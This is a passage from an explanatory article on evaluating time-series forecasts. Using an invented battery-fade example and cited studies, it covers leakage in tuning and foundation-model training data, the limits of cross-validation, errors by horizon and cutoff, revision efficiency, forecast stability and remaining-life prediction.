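| 300, 400 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| All with known outcomes, retuned each time | 2.5, 3, 4 | 5.8 |

The first two rows use losses that nobody could have known at 600 cycles, while the last two rows don't. The tuning in the third row stops at 400 cycles because the forecast from 500 is for 700 cycles, so its error is still unknown at the first reporting cutoff. In general, the last tuning cutoff must come at least one full horizon before the first reporting cutoff.

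In the fourth row, the tester retunes at every cutoff using all outcomes known by then, much as Singh and colleagues periodically retuned their bond-yield models. This takes more computation but matches what a forecaster who regularly retunes would do.

With a single battery, tuning on earlier cutoffs means tuning on data from when the battery was younger. The errors are large in the rows tuned this way because the rule was set before the capacity fade accelerated. If other batteries have already failed, the tester can tune on them instead and keep every cutoff of the test battery for reporting.

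The separation works only if the tester looks at the reporting cutoffs once. If a disappointing result leads to more tuning, those cutoffs become tuning cutoffs too. Monahan and da Silva guarded against this by running their test on set-aside stations only once. The choice of datasets, like the choice of method, can also skew results. Meyer and colleagues cite a finding that carefully selecting just four test datasets could make 46% of the models in a benchmark look like the best.

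### Models trained in advance

Time series foundation models, such as Chronos-2 from the household electricity comparison, are large models trained in advance on huge collections of series so that users can forecast a new series without further training. Even if a rolling-origin test gives such a model only the data up to each cutoff, the model may already have trained on the data after that cutoff.

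Meyer and colleagues traced the data behind 22 of these models. Of the 401 datasets they identified, only 6% had never been used to train a model. Datasets that one developer used for training were often used by another for testing. For example, Lag-Llama and Timer were trained on a dataset of Australian electricity demand that was used to test Chronos and TimesFM on supposedly unseen series.

Overlaps are hard to find because people rename, rescale and resample datasets when they republish them. One electricity dataset is called "ElectricityLoadDiagrams20112014", "Electricity" and "ECL" in different collections. The tester therefore has to compare the numbers as well as the names, allowing for changes of scale and frequency.

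The GIFT-Eval benchmark paper tried to measure the effect by comparing two versions of a model called Moirai: an existing one whose training data included 0.1% of the test data, and a new one trained without any. In the figures that Meyer and colleagues reproduce, the contaminated version's average percentage error was 8 points lower on short horizons and 29 points lower on long ones. Larger models benefited more from the contamination.

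These averages are rough. The two versions were trained on different collections, so the overlap may not explain the whole difference. On one taxi dataset, the contaminated version did worse at medium horizons for all three model sizes. Some figures for one dataset are also identical to those for another at different horizons, which looks like a copying error.

A model can also benefit from closely related series without being trained on the test series. Meyer and colleagues trained a small neural network on 484 series, including seven stock indices from outside the S&P 500, and had it forecast the S&P 500 during 2020. In one version the stock data stopped in December 2019, before the pandemic crash, and in the other they continued through December 2020. Up to May 1, the average error was 217 index points for the first version and 190 for the second. After that, the errors were almost equal.

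The second version did better during the crash in eight of ten training runs. If the versions were equally good, a result at least that favorable would occur about 5% of the time, so the evidence is only suggestive. Still, only seven of the 484 series carried the leak, and commercial models train on far more data. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the effect in real foundation models is largely unknown.

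One proposal sets two requirements for future benchmarks. First, developers should be free to train on anything, so the benchmark's designers must supply test data that no model could have seen. Second, every test observation must come after the latest date in the training data of any model in the comparison. The test period therefore has to start later whenever someone adds a model with more recent training data.

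The second requirement leaves few usable cutoffs for a rolling-origin test. Suppose the newest model's training data end on June 30 and the tester has daily data up to December 5. If the cutoffs are weekly and the forecasts look 30 days ahead, the tester can use only 19 cutoffs, the last in early November. For slow processes such as battery wear, the tester would need batteries that are still running, because a foundation model may have trained on any public record of batteries that have already failed.

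Some benchmarks partly meet these requirements. GIFT-Eval provides a training collection that doesn't overlap with its test data. This prevents direct contamination if developers use the collection, but not all the test data is later than the training data. TempusBench has 48 forecasting tasks from sources that are not in any known training collection, and proposes adding live tests. Fidel-TS takes its data from live feeds with restricted access. Live tests come closest to meeting both requirements, since no model can train on values that don't exist yet. The M6 forecasting competition was a live test that scored entrants on the future values of financial assets.

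### The dispute over ordinary cross-validation

Ordinary *k*-fold cross-validation divides the observations at random into *k* groups. The tester trains a model on all but one group, tests it on the group left out, and repeats this until every group has been left out once. Most test points therefore have training data from both before and after them. This is leakage by the standard of a rolling-origin test, but some researchers defend the method for short series because it uses every observation for both training and testing, and no model has to learn from only a few early values.

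Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, showed that cross-validation can be valid for purely autoregressive models, which predict each value only from a fixed number of preceding values. The tester arranges the series in rows, each with a few consecutive values as inputs and the next value as the target, and then randomly assigns the rows to groups. If the inputs capture everything that connects one value to the next, only noise remains, and the noise in one row doesn't help predict the noise in another.

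Cross-validation requires the model's errors to be uncorrelated and the series to be stationary, meaning that its statistical behavior doesn't change over time. In simulations with stationary series of 200 values, cross-validation estimated the models' errors more accurately than a test on the last part of the series did.

The tester can check the first condition with the Ljung-Box test, which Hewamalage and colleagues recommend for detecting correlation between errors at different times. A model with too few inputs leaves such correlation, and cross-validation then underestimates how large its errors will be. Caceres and Hyndman's *CVar* documents an R function that cross-validates autoregressive models and includes this test. Models that work through a series from beginning to end, such as exponential smoothing, generally can't be cross-validated this way, because they can't handle the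 gaps left by the test points.

Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, argues that uncorrelated errors are not enough. Split each observation into a predictable part μ and noise ε with variance σ², and let μ̃ be the prediction from a model trained without that observation. Averaged over *T* observations, the expected squared error in cross-validation is

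$$\sigma^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum E(\mu_i-\tilde{\mu}_i)^2 - \frac{2}{T}\sum E(\tilde{\mu}_i\varepsilon_i)$$

The first term is the same for every model, and the second measures how far the model is from the truth. The third is zero for independent data, but generally not for a time series. Each value is also an input in the following row, so its noise affects the fitted model even when the tester leaves out the row in which it is the target. The last observation is an exception because no later row contains it, so cross-validation on that observation is the same as a one-step-ahead forecast.

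This bias can differ between models, so it can change which one scores best. It shrinks toward zero as the series gets longer, so it may be negligible for a long stationary series. Lusompa proves that the bias exists but doesn't measure its size.

### When the series changes over time

The stationarity condition matters more in practice. Hewamalage and colleagues discuss a 2020 experiment that tested it by comparing eleven methods of estimating a model's error. Four were forms of cross-validation, and seven kept the data in time order. The researchers applied each method to the first 70% of a series, then compared its estimate with the model's actual error on the last 30%. The models were a rule-based regression, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and a linear regression, all forecasting one step ahead.

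On artificial stationary series, cross-validation was more accurate than a single split, as Bergmeir and colleagues had found, though some time-ordered tests from several cutoffs did as well or better. The researchers then compared the methods on 174 real series. For the 97 stationary series, the best method was blocked cross-validation, which leaves out unbroken stretches of data instead of scattered points. For the 77 non-stationary series, the best method was to pick ten cutoffs at random, train on the stretch before each and test on the stretch after. Randomized cross-validation ranked last on the non-stationary series and tended to underestimate the error.

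Hewamalage and colleagues object to the choice of models. None of the three was specially adapted to handle trends or other changes, and models like these often can't predict values outside their training range. They argue that no validation method is much use if the model forecasts badly. They suggest removing the trend first, for example by forecasting the change from one value to the next. If the result is stationary, cross-validation may be valid again.

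This objection limits how far the results apply but doesn't invalidate them. People do use such models without removing the trend, and they need to know how large the errors will be even when the model is poor.

*A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series* (Schnaubelt, 2019) provides evidence less open to the objection. Schnaubelt simulated autoregressive series in which the link between successive values slowly changed, a problem that removing a trend doesn't solve. When the link was constant, cross-validation had the smallest errors. As the changes grew stronger, its errors rose faster than those of any other approach, and time-ordered tests became more accurate. With daily prices of S&P 500 shares from 1990 to 2015, randomized cross-validation was again the worst, and the gap between it and the time-ordered tests was about 10% of the estimated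 error.

These comparisons mainly concern how well each method estimates a model's error. Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2021), in *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, point out that choosing the best model is a different task. A method that overestimated every model's error by 10% would still rank the models correctly. Schnaubelt therefore considers low variance more important than low bias for choosing a model.

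### Why cross-validation flatters battery forecasts

Battery wear is not stationary, and neighboring readings predict a missing one very well. When the tester leaves out the reading at 700 cycles, the average of the readings at 600 and 800 is 89.5%, 0.5 points below the actual 90%. A forecast of the same reading made at 600 cycles with the three-reading line misses by 1.7 points.

Part of that difference comes from using two different methods, so the table also tests the averaging method as a forecast. In cross-validation, the two readings closest to the target are on either side of it, whereas at a real cutoff they are the last two readings before it.

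| Target (cycles) | Average of the readings on either side | Average of the last two readings | Three-reading line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 700 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| 800 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 1.7 |
| 900 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 1.7 |

The errors are absolute, in percentage points, and each forecast is one step ahead. Averaging looks excellent at every age in cross-validation, but it forecasts much worse than the line and gets worse as the battery fades faster. Decision trees and nearest-neighbor methods, which predict from averages of similar training examples, can also look accurate in cross-validation but forecast poorly if age is one of their inputs.

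Removing the trend, as Hewamalage and colleagues suggest, doesn't make this battery's readings stationary. After 500 cycles the losses between readings also have a trend, and even the changes in those losses shift from 0 to 1 at the knee-onset.

Another approach is to leave a gap around each test block. In *h*-blocked cross-validation, the tester discards *h* observations on each side so that the training data are less closely related to the test block. According to Schnaubelt, *h* should be large enough that observations that far apart are independent. No such distance exists for a battery's capacity readings, because they all belong to the same decline. A similar practice in finance, called purging, removes training examples whose targets overlap the test period.

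The next table compares two predictions of the reading at 700 cycles, which is left out as part of gaps of different widths. One prediction is the average of the nearest remaining readings. The other comes from a line fitted to the last three readings before the gap. Errors are the actual value minus the prediction.

| Readings removed on each side | Readings averaged (cycles) | Error of the average | Error of the line |
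|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 and 800 | +0.5 | −1.7 |
| 1 | 500 and 900 | +2.0 | −3.0 |
| 2 | 400 and 1,000 | +4.5 | −3.0 |

A wider gap makes the test harder, and with two readings removed on each side, the average is less accurate than the forecast. But the average is always too low, while the line is always too high. Widening the gap changes the size of the error, but the test still isn't a forecast because the training data include readings from after the target. A tester who relied on the average would expect the battery to do better than predicted, when it will wear out sooner than the line predicts.

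With records from many batteries, the tester can cross-validate by holding out whole batteries instead of single readings. The tester holds out each battery in turn, trains the model on the others, and forecasts the held-out battery from a series of cutoffs, using only that battery's readings up to each cutoff. The model can train on the other batteries' complete records as long as those batteries would have failed before the forecasts were due.

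## Reading the errors by cutoff, horizon and target date

The table below lists the errors of the three-reading line, the straight line fitted to the battery's last three readings. Each error is the actual value minus the forecast, in percentage points.

| Cutoff (cycles) | 1 step ahead | 2 steps ahead | 3 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 400 | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| 500 | −1 | −3 | −6 |
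| 600 | −1.7 | −4.2 | −7.7 |
| 700 | −1.7 | −4.2 | −7.7 |
| 800 | −1.7 | −4.2 | |

Comparing the columns shows how accuracy falls as the horizon grows. Reading down one column shows whether the method gets better or worse as the battery ages. Reading along a diagonal shows how the forecasts for one target date change as the cutoff gets closer to it.

### By horizon

The next table averages the absolute errors over the five cutoffs that all three horizons share, 300 to 700 cycles. It also includes the line fitted to all the readings.

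| Horizon | Persistence error | Error, last three readings | Skill | Error, all readings | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.61 | 1.5 | 0.31 |
| 2 steps | 5.2 | 2.5 | 0.53 | 3.4 | 0.34 |
| 3 steps | 9.2 | 5.1 | 0.45 | 6.3 | 0.31 |

Every method's error grows with the horizon because the battery has more time to change. Skill shows whether a method keeps its advantage over persistence at longer horizons. The three-reading line loses part of its advantage because any mistake in its slope causes a larger error further ahead, while the full-history line has a smaller advantage but keeps it.

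The best method can depend on the horizon. In *ModelRadar*, Cerqueira, Roque and Soares (2025) compared 24 methods on 75,797 monthly and quarterly series. NHITS, a neural network, had the lowest error on average and at the longest horizon, but ETS and Theta, two much older statistical methods, beat it one step ahead. Someone who needs only next month's figure could not see this from an average over all horizons.

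If the forecast serves one decision, the tester can report only the error at the horizon that matters for it. If several horizons matter, *Beyond Accuracy* (Ma, Pomazkin and colleagues, 2026) suggests weighting them, with the most weight on forecasts issued shortly before the decision.

### By cutoff

The table below keeps the horizon at two steps and follows the skill of both lines from cutoff to cutoff.

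| Cutoff (cycles) | Persistence error | Skill, all readings | Skill, last three readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 400 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 500 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 600 | 7 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 700 | 9 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| 800 | 11 | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Average | 6.2 | 0.26 | 0.55 |

The averages rank the lines correctly but don't show the main difference between them. The full-history line loses nearly all its skill by 800 cycles, while the three-reading line recovers. For an old battery, the full-history line's expected skill is 0.06, well below its average of 0.26.

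From 600 cycles on, the three-reading line misses by 4.2 points every time, so its skill recovers only because persistence gets worse. A skill score depends on the benchmark's errors as well as the method's, so the tester should print the raw errors next to it.

There are also two ways to average skill. The bottom row uses the average errors, which gives the full-history line a skill of 1 − 4.6/6.2 = 0.26. Averaging the six skill values instead gives 0.42 for the full-history line and 0.60 for the three-reading line. These figures are higher because the easy early cutoffs count as much as the late ones. Averaging the skill values is also unstable when persistence has little error. If persistence misses by 2 points, an extra error of 1 point lowers the skill at that cutoff by 0.5, and if persistence is exactly right, skill is undefined. Comparing the average errors avoids both problems, but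 a report should say which average it uses.

### What a single average conceals

The next table summarizes the same two-step forecasts in several ways. It also includes the rule of thumb that the battery will lose 4 points over the next 200 cycles. A miss of more than 5 points counts as a failure.

| Method | Mean error | Median error | Range | Mean of the two worst | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
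| Line through all readings | 4.6 | 4.2 | 0 to 10.4 | 9.1 | 3 of 6 |
| Line through last three | 2.75 | 3.6 | 0 to 4.2 | 4.2 | 0 of 6 |
| Rule of thumb | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1 to 7 | 6.0 | 1 of 6 |

The three-reading line has the lowest mean error, but the rule of thumb has the lowest median error. The rule's errors are small in the middle of the battery's life and large at the end, and the median doesn't reflect how large those late errors are.

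A median is useful when a few large errors come from events that have little to do with the method, such as a faulty meter reading. It is a poor headline figure for a battery, because the largest errors tend to come late in the battery's life, when the owner most needs the forecast. If the mean and median differ a lot, the tester should check which cutoffs cause the difference before choosing a headline figure.

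The mean of the worst cases is a small version of what Cerqueira and colleagues call expected shortfall, a term from finance. It is the average error over the worst share α of the cases. If there are *n* errors and *k* is α*n* rounded down, then

$$\text{expected shortfall} = \frac{L_1 + L_2 + \cdots + L_k}{k}$$

where *L*₁ is the largest error, *L*₂ the second largest, and so on. In the table above, α is one third and *k* is 2.

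Cerqueira and colleagues compared methods on average error and on expected shortfall, the average of the worst 10% of errors (α = 10%). LightGBM ranked poorly on average error but second on expected shortfall, while ETS did well on average error and poorly on expected shortfall. They forecast each series from a single cutoff, so the worst cases are difficult series. In a rolling-origin test, the same formula can be used to find difficult cutoffs.

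The share of cutoffs at which a method fails is the easiest of these figures to explain to forecast users. The tester has to define failure in advance, either as an error too large for the decision the forecast supports or as a forecast no better than persistence. In the Elche air-quality study, XGBoost's one-day-ahead forecasts did no better than persistence in 34 of 47 folds, so their poor average was not just the result of a few terrible months.

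The spread of errors can also change while the typical error stays the same. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, trained models on one year of data ending at a random date and tested them at a random later date. They repeated this 20,000 times, with data on weather, flight delays, hospital waits and share prices. For each model, they plotted the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the error against the time since training. Some models kept a reasonably low median while the gap between the upper and lower curves widened, so the median alone would not have shown that these models had become less dependable.

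### Why the errors grow

Errors can grow because a model is going out of date, but also because of a harder period or outdated readings in a growing training window. Steady errors are ambiguous too. *A Machine Learning Approach for Estimating Person Counts Using Anonymous WiFi Data* plotted the weekly errors of models that estimate how many people are in a university library. The errors stayed around 8 to 10 people for four months, and the study found no evidence that the models were getting worse. But if the later weeks were easier, they could have masked some decline. Scoring a newly trained model on the same weeks would have shown whether they did.

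To separate the causes, the tester can train a model at several cutoffs and score each version on every later target. The table shows the absolute errors, in percentage points, for the simple battery model from the section on training. That model starts from the latest reading and subtracts a fixed loss per 100 cycles. Every forecast starts from a reading taken 200 cycles before the target, so only the age of the loss rate differs within a column.

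| Loss rate set at (cycles) | Target 500 | 600 | 700 | 800 | 900 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 400 | | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 500 | | | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 600 | | | | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 700 | | | | | 3 | 5 |
| 800 | | | | | | 3 |

The error of the model trained at 300 cycles grows from 0 to 9 points across the top row. The lowest entry in each column is the error of the newest model available for that target, and it also grows, from 0 to 3 points. So 3 of the 9 points at 1,000 cycles come from the battery becoming harder to forecast, even for a newly trained model, and the other 6 come from using an old loss rate.

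The last column also shows when the loss rate went out of date. Rates set at 300, 400 and 500 cycles are equally bad, although the first is 200 cycles older than the last, and rates set later are better. The model's age therefore matters less than whether it was trained before or after the fade began to speed up, which points to a change of regime.

| Possible cause | What to compare | What the tester would see |
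|---|---|---|
| A harder period | Newly trained models and persistence on successive targets | Their errors grow too |
| An ageing model | Old and new models on the same target | The old model is worse |
| A change of regime | Models trained before and after a given date, on the same later targets | Errors depend on the side of the date more than on the model's age |
| Outdated training data | Short and long windows with the same cutoff and target | The long window is worse |

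Research on language models uses the same kind of table, because language changes after a model is trained. *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (2021) criticizes studies that use only one column, with several training periods but a single test period. Such a study can show whether newer training data help on that test, but not whether a model gets worse over time. In the battery example, the conclusion would also depend on which column was used, since the date of training seems to make no difference at 700 cycles but a large one at 1,000.

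A single column can still show whether older training data makes forecasts worse, if the amount of data stays the same. *Mind the Gap* (2021) used a fixed test set from 2018 and 2019 and trained 11 language models on equally large datasets, each ending six months earlier than the one before. The older the data, the worse the model predicted the test text, and a shortage of data can't explain the decline. The pattern was similar for other test years.

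Some studies reduce the table to one number. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), which tests models that predict suicide attempts, compares a model trained some years earlier with one trained on data from the target year, and averages the relative loss over all target years. *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (2021) fits a straight line to the loss in performance as the gap between training and testing grows, and reports the slope.

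For the battery's last column, such a line gives about 1.3 points of extra error for every 100 cycles since training. A slope summarises gradual ageing reasonably well, but this model's loss rate added no extra error until the fade sped up, so relying on the slope would lead to refitting at the wrong time.

### By target date

Forecasts for one target date usually change as the cutoff moves forward. The forecast revision is the new forecast minus the previous one:

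$$r_{t|s} = \hat{y}_{t|s} - \hat{y}_{t|s-1}$$

Here *t* is the target date and *s* is the cutoff. The table shows the three-reading line's forecasts of the battery's capacity at 1,000 cycles, when the actual capacity was 75%.

| Cutoff (cycles) | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 | 700 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast (%) | 90 | 90 | 90 | 87.2 | 82.7 | 79.2 |
| Revision (points) | – | 0 | 0 | −2.8 | −4.5 | −3.5 |
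| Error (points) | −15 | −15 | −15 | −12.2 | −7.7 | −4.2 |

A forecast is stable if its revisions are small. *On Forecast Stability* (Godahewa, Bergmeir and colleagues, 2023) calls this vertical stability and distinguishes it from horizontal stability, which means that the forecasts made at one cutoff change smoothly from one target date to the next. Other researchers call large revisions "jumpiness", "churn" or, in supply-chain planning, "nervousness".

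Revisions matter because people act on forecasts before the final one arrives. In *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts*, Van Belle, Wen and colleagues (2026) simulated a shop that orders perishable goods three periods ahead and can change the order twice, at a cost. The shop could use either of two forecasters that were equally accurate at every horizon. The stable forecaster started too high or too low and moved steadily toward the truth, with average revisions of 2 units and then 1. The unstable one overshot the truth each time, with average revisions of 6 units and then 3.

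Although the forecasters would have looked the same in a table of errors by horizon, the shop's average profit was 0.8% to 3.5% higher with the stable one when it ordered early and adjusted later. The forecasters were equally profitable when the shop waited until the last moment to order, because it never used the earlier forecasts.

Small revisions don't show that a forecast is accurate, however. The battery forecast for cycle 1,000 is the same at every cutoff from 300 to 500 cycles, and it is 15 points too high. The readings up to cycle 500 lie on a straight line, so they give no sign of the coming knee.

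### Revisions that keep the same direction

From 600 cycles on, every revision of the battery forecast is downward. The economist William Nordhaus explained why such a pattern is a warning. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, calls a forecast efficient if it contains all the information available when the forecaster makes it. If *I* is the information at the cutoff *s* and the forecast is the expected value given that information, then

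$$E\left(\hat{y}_{t|s+1} - \hat{y}_{t|s} \mid I_s\right) = 0$$

A forecaster who already expects to lower the forecast next month should lower it now. Only news should change an efficient forecast, and on average news should raise it as much as lower it. Past revisions are part of the available information, so they shouldn't help to predict the next revision or the final error. If one downward revision tends to follow another, the forecaster is responding to news too slowly.

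Nordhaus tested forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices. In 50 of 51 tests, successive revisions were positively correlated, so they tended to keep the same direction. Forecasters sometimes do this on purpose. Van Belle and colleagues quote one who told Nordhaus that "a more accurate but jumpy forecast would drive his customers crazy".

The battery's owner could have used the pattern by lowering each revised forecast again by the amount of the revision. The forecasts for 1,000 cycles made at 600, 700 and 800 would then have been 84.3%, 78.2% and 75.7%. The last would have missed by 0.7 points instead of 4.2. The information needed for this correction was in the earlier forecasts, which the three-reading line didn't use.

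Both forecasters in the shop simulation were inefficient too. Each one's second revision was always half as large as the first, in the same direction for the stable forecaster and in the opposite direction for the unstable one. Anyone who noticed either pattern could have predicted the second revision. So Nordhaus's test detects forecasters who overreact and then have to reverse themselves, but it doesn't simply favor stable forecasts.

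Messina, Sinclair and Stekler (2014), in *What Can We Learn From Revisions to the Greenbook Forecasts?*, use a regression to tell the two faults apart. It relates the final error to the latest revision:

$$y_t - \hat{y}_{t|s} = a_0 + a_1\, r_{t|s} + u_t$$

For an efficient forecast, *a*₀ and *a*₁ are both zero. A positive *a*₁ means that the forecaster revised the forecast too little, and a negative *a*₁ means that the forecaster revised it too much. A nonzero *a*₀ means that the forecasts are generally too high or too low.

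For the three-reading line's two-step forecasts from the six cutoffs, *a*₀ is −1.5 and *a*₁ is 0.84. The forecasts were too high even without a revision, and each downward revision should have been larger by almost a point for every point of revision. Six overlapping forecasts of one battery are far too few for a significance test. Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, considers pooling revisions for different events when there are few forecasts of each. For batteries, this would mean combining revisions from many cells.

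Slow revision is common but not universal. Messina and colleagues tested the US Federal Reserve staff's forecasts of growth, unemployment and inflation, mostly from 1975 to 2008. Across variables and horizons, the few significant values of *a*₁ were all negative, so the staff had sometimes overreacted. Studies of other forecasters have found both slow revision and overreaction, depending on the country, the variable and the horizon.

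### Measures of stability

Researchers measure stability in several ways, which can disagree about the same forecasts. The Flip-Flop Index, from Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, adds up the sizes of all the revisions, subtracts the range of the forecasts, and divides by the number of forecasts minus two:

$$\text{FFI} = \frac{\sum |r| - (\max \hat{y} - \min \hat{y})}{n-2}$$

scores' *Flip-Flop Index*, a tutorial for a Python package, gives an example with seven successive temperature forecasts for one day: 28, 25, 26, 20, 18, 23 and 21 °C. The revisions add up to 19 degrees and the range is 10, so the index is 9/5 = 1.8 degrees. A forecast that falls from 28 to 21 without ever rising scores 0.

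The battery forecasts for 1,000 cycles also score 0, because they never rise. The index therefore rates them as perfectly stable, but Nordhaus's test treats their steady decline as a fault. The index reflects how often users would have to reverse a decision, while Nordhaus's test checks whether the forecaster could have foreseen the revisions. Griffiths, Loveday and colleagues (2021) extend the index to wind directions in *Circular Flip-Flop Index*. They caution that the index doesn't measure skill and that too much stability may also indicate a problem.

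Another index, which Ma and colleagues attribute to Ehret, does use the outcome, penalizing forecasts that move away from the actual value or swing from one side of it to the other. The battery forecasts would do well on it, since each revision after 500 cycles brings them closer to 75%. The index gives little information about the size of the errors, so Ehret recommends reporting it with a measure of accuracy.

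Measurement noise makes the forecasts less stable. If each battery reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, noise alone would typically change the three-reading line's two-step forecast at 800 cycles by 3.5 points from the previous forecast for the same date. That is as large as the revision caused by the battery's actual decline. For the full-history line, which follows the battery less well, the typical change from noise would be only 0.6 points.

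One remedy is to mix the new forecast with the old one. Godahewa and colleagues calculate

$$\hat{y}^{\text{stable}}_{t|s} = w\,\hat{y}_{t|s-1} + (1-w)\,\hat{y}_{t|s}$$

where a larger weight *w* gives smaller revisions. It works with any forecasting method, because it changes only the finished forecasts. On some of their four datasets, the mixed forecasts were both more stable and more accurate than the originals. On the others, they were much more stable and slightly less accurate.

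Mixing improves accuracy when revisions are mostly noise, because the noise partly averages out, but it reduces accuracy when revisions are already too small. With *w* = 0.5, the battery forecast made at 800 cycles for 1,000 would be 80.9% instead of 79.2%, and its error would grow from 4.2 to 5.9 points. The tester can tell which case applies by checking whether past revisions tended to reverse or to continue.

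A model can also be trained to produce stable forecasts. Ma and colleagues trained a seasonal statistical model for both accuracy and stability on hourly series from the M4 competition. The variance among its forecasts for the same hour was 15.8% lower than with standard training. Its squared error was 3.9% higher one hour ahead but about 6% lower at 9 to 12 hours, so a test of one-step forecasts alone would have shown only the increase in error.

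### Retraining, accuracy and stability

Every refit gives a model new parameters, which can change its forecasts even if the new data contain little new information. In *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, Zanotti asked whether retraining less often makes forecasts more stable. He used the M5 and VN1 sales data and the ten global models from his work on accuracy, and added 2,557 daily M4 competition series covering finance, industry and other fields. Some of the slower models ran on only part of the data.

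The cutoffs moved forward one day or one week at a time, so neighboring forecasts overlapped on all but one target. Zanotti measured the revisions with the symmetric mean absolute percentage change, or sMAPC. For forecasts up to *H* steps ahead from cutoffs *s* − 1 and *s*, it is

$$\text{sMAPC} = \frac{200}{H-1}\sum_{t=s+1}^{s+H-1}\frac{|\hat{y}_{t|s}-\hat{y}_{t|s-1}|}{|\hat{y}_{t|s}|+|\hat{y}_{t|s-1}|}$$

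The minus sign in the paper's denominator must be a misprint, because two identical forecasts would make the denominator zero. When the three-reading line forecasts up to three steps ahead from cutoffs at 700 and 800 cycles, the two cutoffs share the targets 900 and 1,000. From the first cutoff to the second, the forecast for 900 falls from 85.2% to 82.7% and the forecast for 1,000 from 82.7% to 79.2%, which gives an sMAPC of 3.7%. The sMAPC between the cutoffs at 400 and 500 cycles is 0.

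For most global models, revisions stayed about the same or got smaller as the time between refits grew. They shrank most for CatBoost and two neural networks, LSTM and TCN. Most of the less frequent refitting schedules differed significantly in stability from the most frequent one. Accuracy barely fell, as in his earlier study, and some neural networks became more accurate on the M4 data.

Zanotti also measured the stability of prediction intervals, using a new metric that compares each quantile of the forecast with the same quantile one cutoff earlier. (The 95% quantile is the value the outcome should stay below 95% of the time.) The retraining schedule made little difference to interval stability on daily data. On weekly data, some models improved and others didn't change much. Infrequent retraining again harmed the accuracy of the intervals more than that of the point forecasts.

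The new measure uses weights from a standard accuracy score that treats misses above and below a quantile differently, so lowering the 95% quantile counts 19 times as much as raising it by the same amount. But a shop that sets its stock by that quantile may find both changes equally disruptive.

For comparison, Zanotti tested two local methods, ARIMA and ETS, which fit a separate model to each series. Their forecasts became steadily more stable and less accurate as the models were refitted less often. Zanotti suggests global models avoid most of this trade-off because they learn from many series at once, so a few new observations of one series matter less. He recommends retraining global models every 21 to 30 days for daily data and up to every 8 weeks for weekly data, as a compromise between accuracy and stability.

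The invented battery behaves more like the local methods. If the owner uses the simple model with a fixed loss per 100 cycles and never refits the loss rate, the forecast for 1,000 cycles falls from 90% at a cutoff of 500 to 84% at 800, a total revision of 6 points. If the owner refits at every reading, it falls from 90% to 78%, a revision of 12 points. Never refitting halves the revisions, but the forecast made at 800 cycles is then 9 points too high instead of 3.

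## Predicting when a failure threshold will be reached

A forecast of end of life has no fixed horizon. The invented battery will cross its 80% threshold 417 cycles after a cutoff of 500 cycles, but only 117 cycles after a cutoff of 800. The tester now measures errors in cycles instead of percentage points.

To forecast end of life, the tester extends the fitted line until it reaches 80%. At 800 cycles, for example, the last three readings average 89.67% at an average age of 700 cycles, and the line falls by 3.5 points per 100 cycles. It crosses the threshold at

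$$700 + 100 \times \frac{89.67-80}{3.5} \approx 976 \text{ cycles}$$

The true end of life is 917. The table gives the forecasts from four cutoffs, with the delays calculated before rounding.

| Cutoff (cycles) | True remaining life | End of life, last three readings | Too late by | End of life, all readings | Too late by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 417 | 2,000 | 1,083 | 2,000 | 1,083 |
| 600 | 317 | 1,478 | 561 | 1,823 | 906 |
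| 700 | 217 | 1,107 | 190 | 1,572 | 655 |
| 800 | 117 | 976 | 60 | 1,340 | 424 |

### Why these errors should not be averaged

Engineers call the prediction of remaining useful life "prognostics". In *Metrics for Offline Evaluation of Prognostic Performance*, Saxena, Celaya and colleagues (2010) argue that the usual error averages don't suit it. An early forecast is harder than a late one because it has less data on how the unit is wearing out and has to predict further ahead, so a simple average over both doesn't fairly summarize either. Saxena and colleagues consider it reasonable to average errors at a fixed horizon, or to compare forecasts made at the same time before failure.

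The average also depends on where the cutoffs fall. Over the four cutoffs in the table, the three-reading line's predictions are 473 cycles too late on average. Adding cutoffs at 300 and 400 cycles raises this to 677, while adding one at 900 instead lowers it to 381.

The end-of-life error can also shrink without the method getting better at forecasting wear. As the cutoff moves from 600 to 800 cycles, the three-reading line's end-of-life error falls from 561 cycles to 60, but its capacity forecast 200 cycles ahead misses by 4.2 points at every cutoff. The end-of-life error shrinks because the line has less distance to cover and because it is steeper, so each point of capacity corresponds to fewer cycles.

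Forecasts improve in this way even if the model learns nothing about the rate of fade. If the owner starts from the latest reading and always assumes a loss of 1 point per 100 cycles, the forecasts made at 500, 600, 700, 800 and 900 cycles are 2,000, 1,900, 1,700, 1,400 and 1,000 cycles. The error falls from 1,083 cycles to 83, although the assumed loss rate is still wrong.

The persistence forecast can't serve as a benchmark here because it holds capacity constant and so never predicts a failure. A simple alternative is the average lifetime of similar batteries that have already failed, minus the current battery's age. A fitted line also gives no failure date if capacity recovers briefly and the last three readings rise, because the line then never reaches 80%. The tester should report how often this happens, since leaving out those cutoffs would make the method look more reliable than it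 is.

### Prognostic horizon

Saxena and colleagues propose applying four measures in order. In the formulas below, *t*_E is the true end of life, *r*(*t*) is the true remaining life at cutoff *t*, and *r̂*(*t*) is its forecast.

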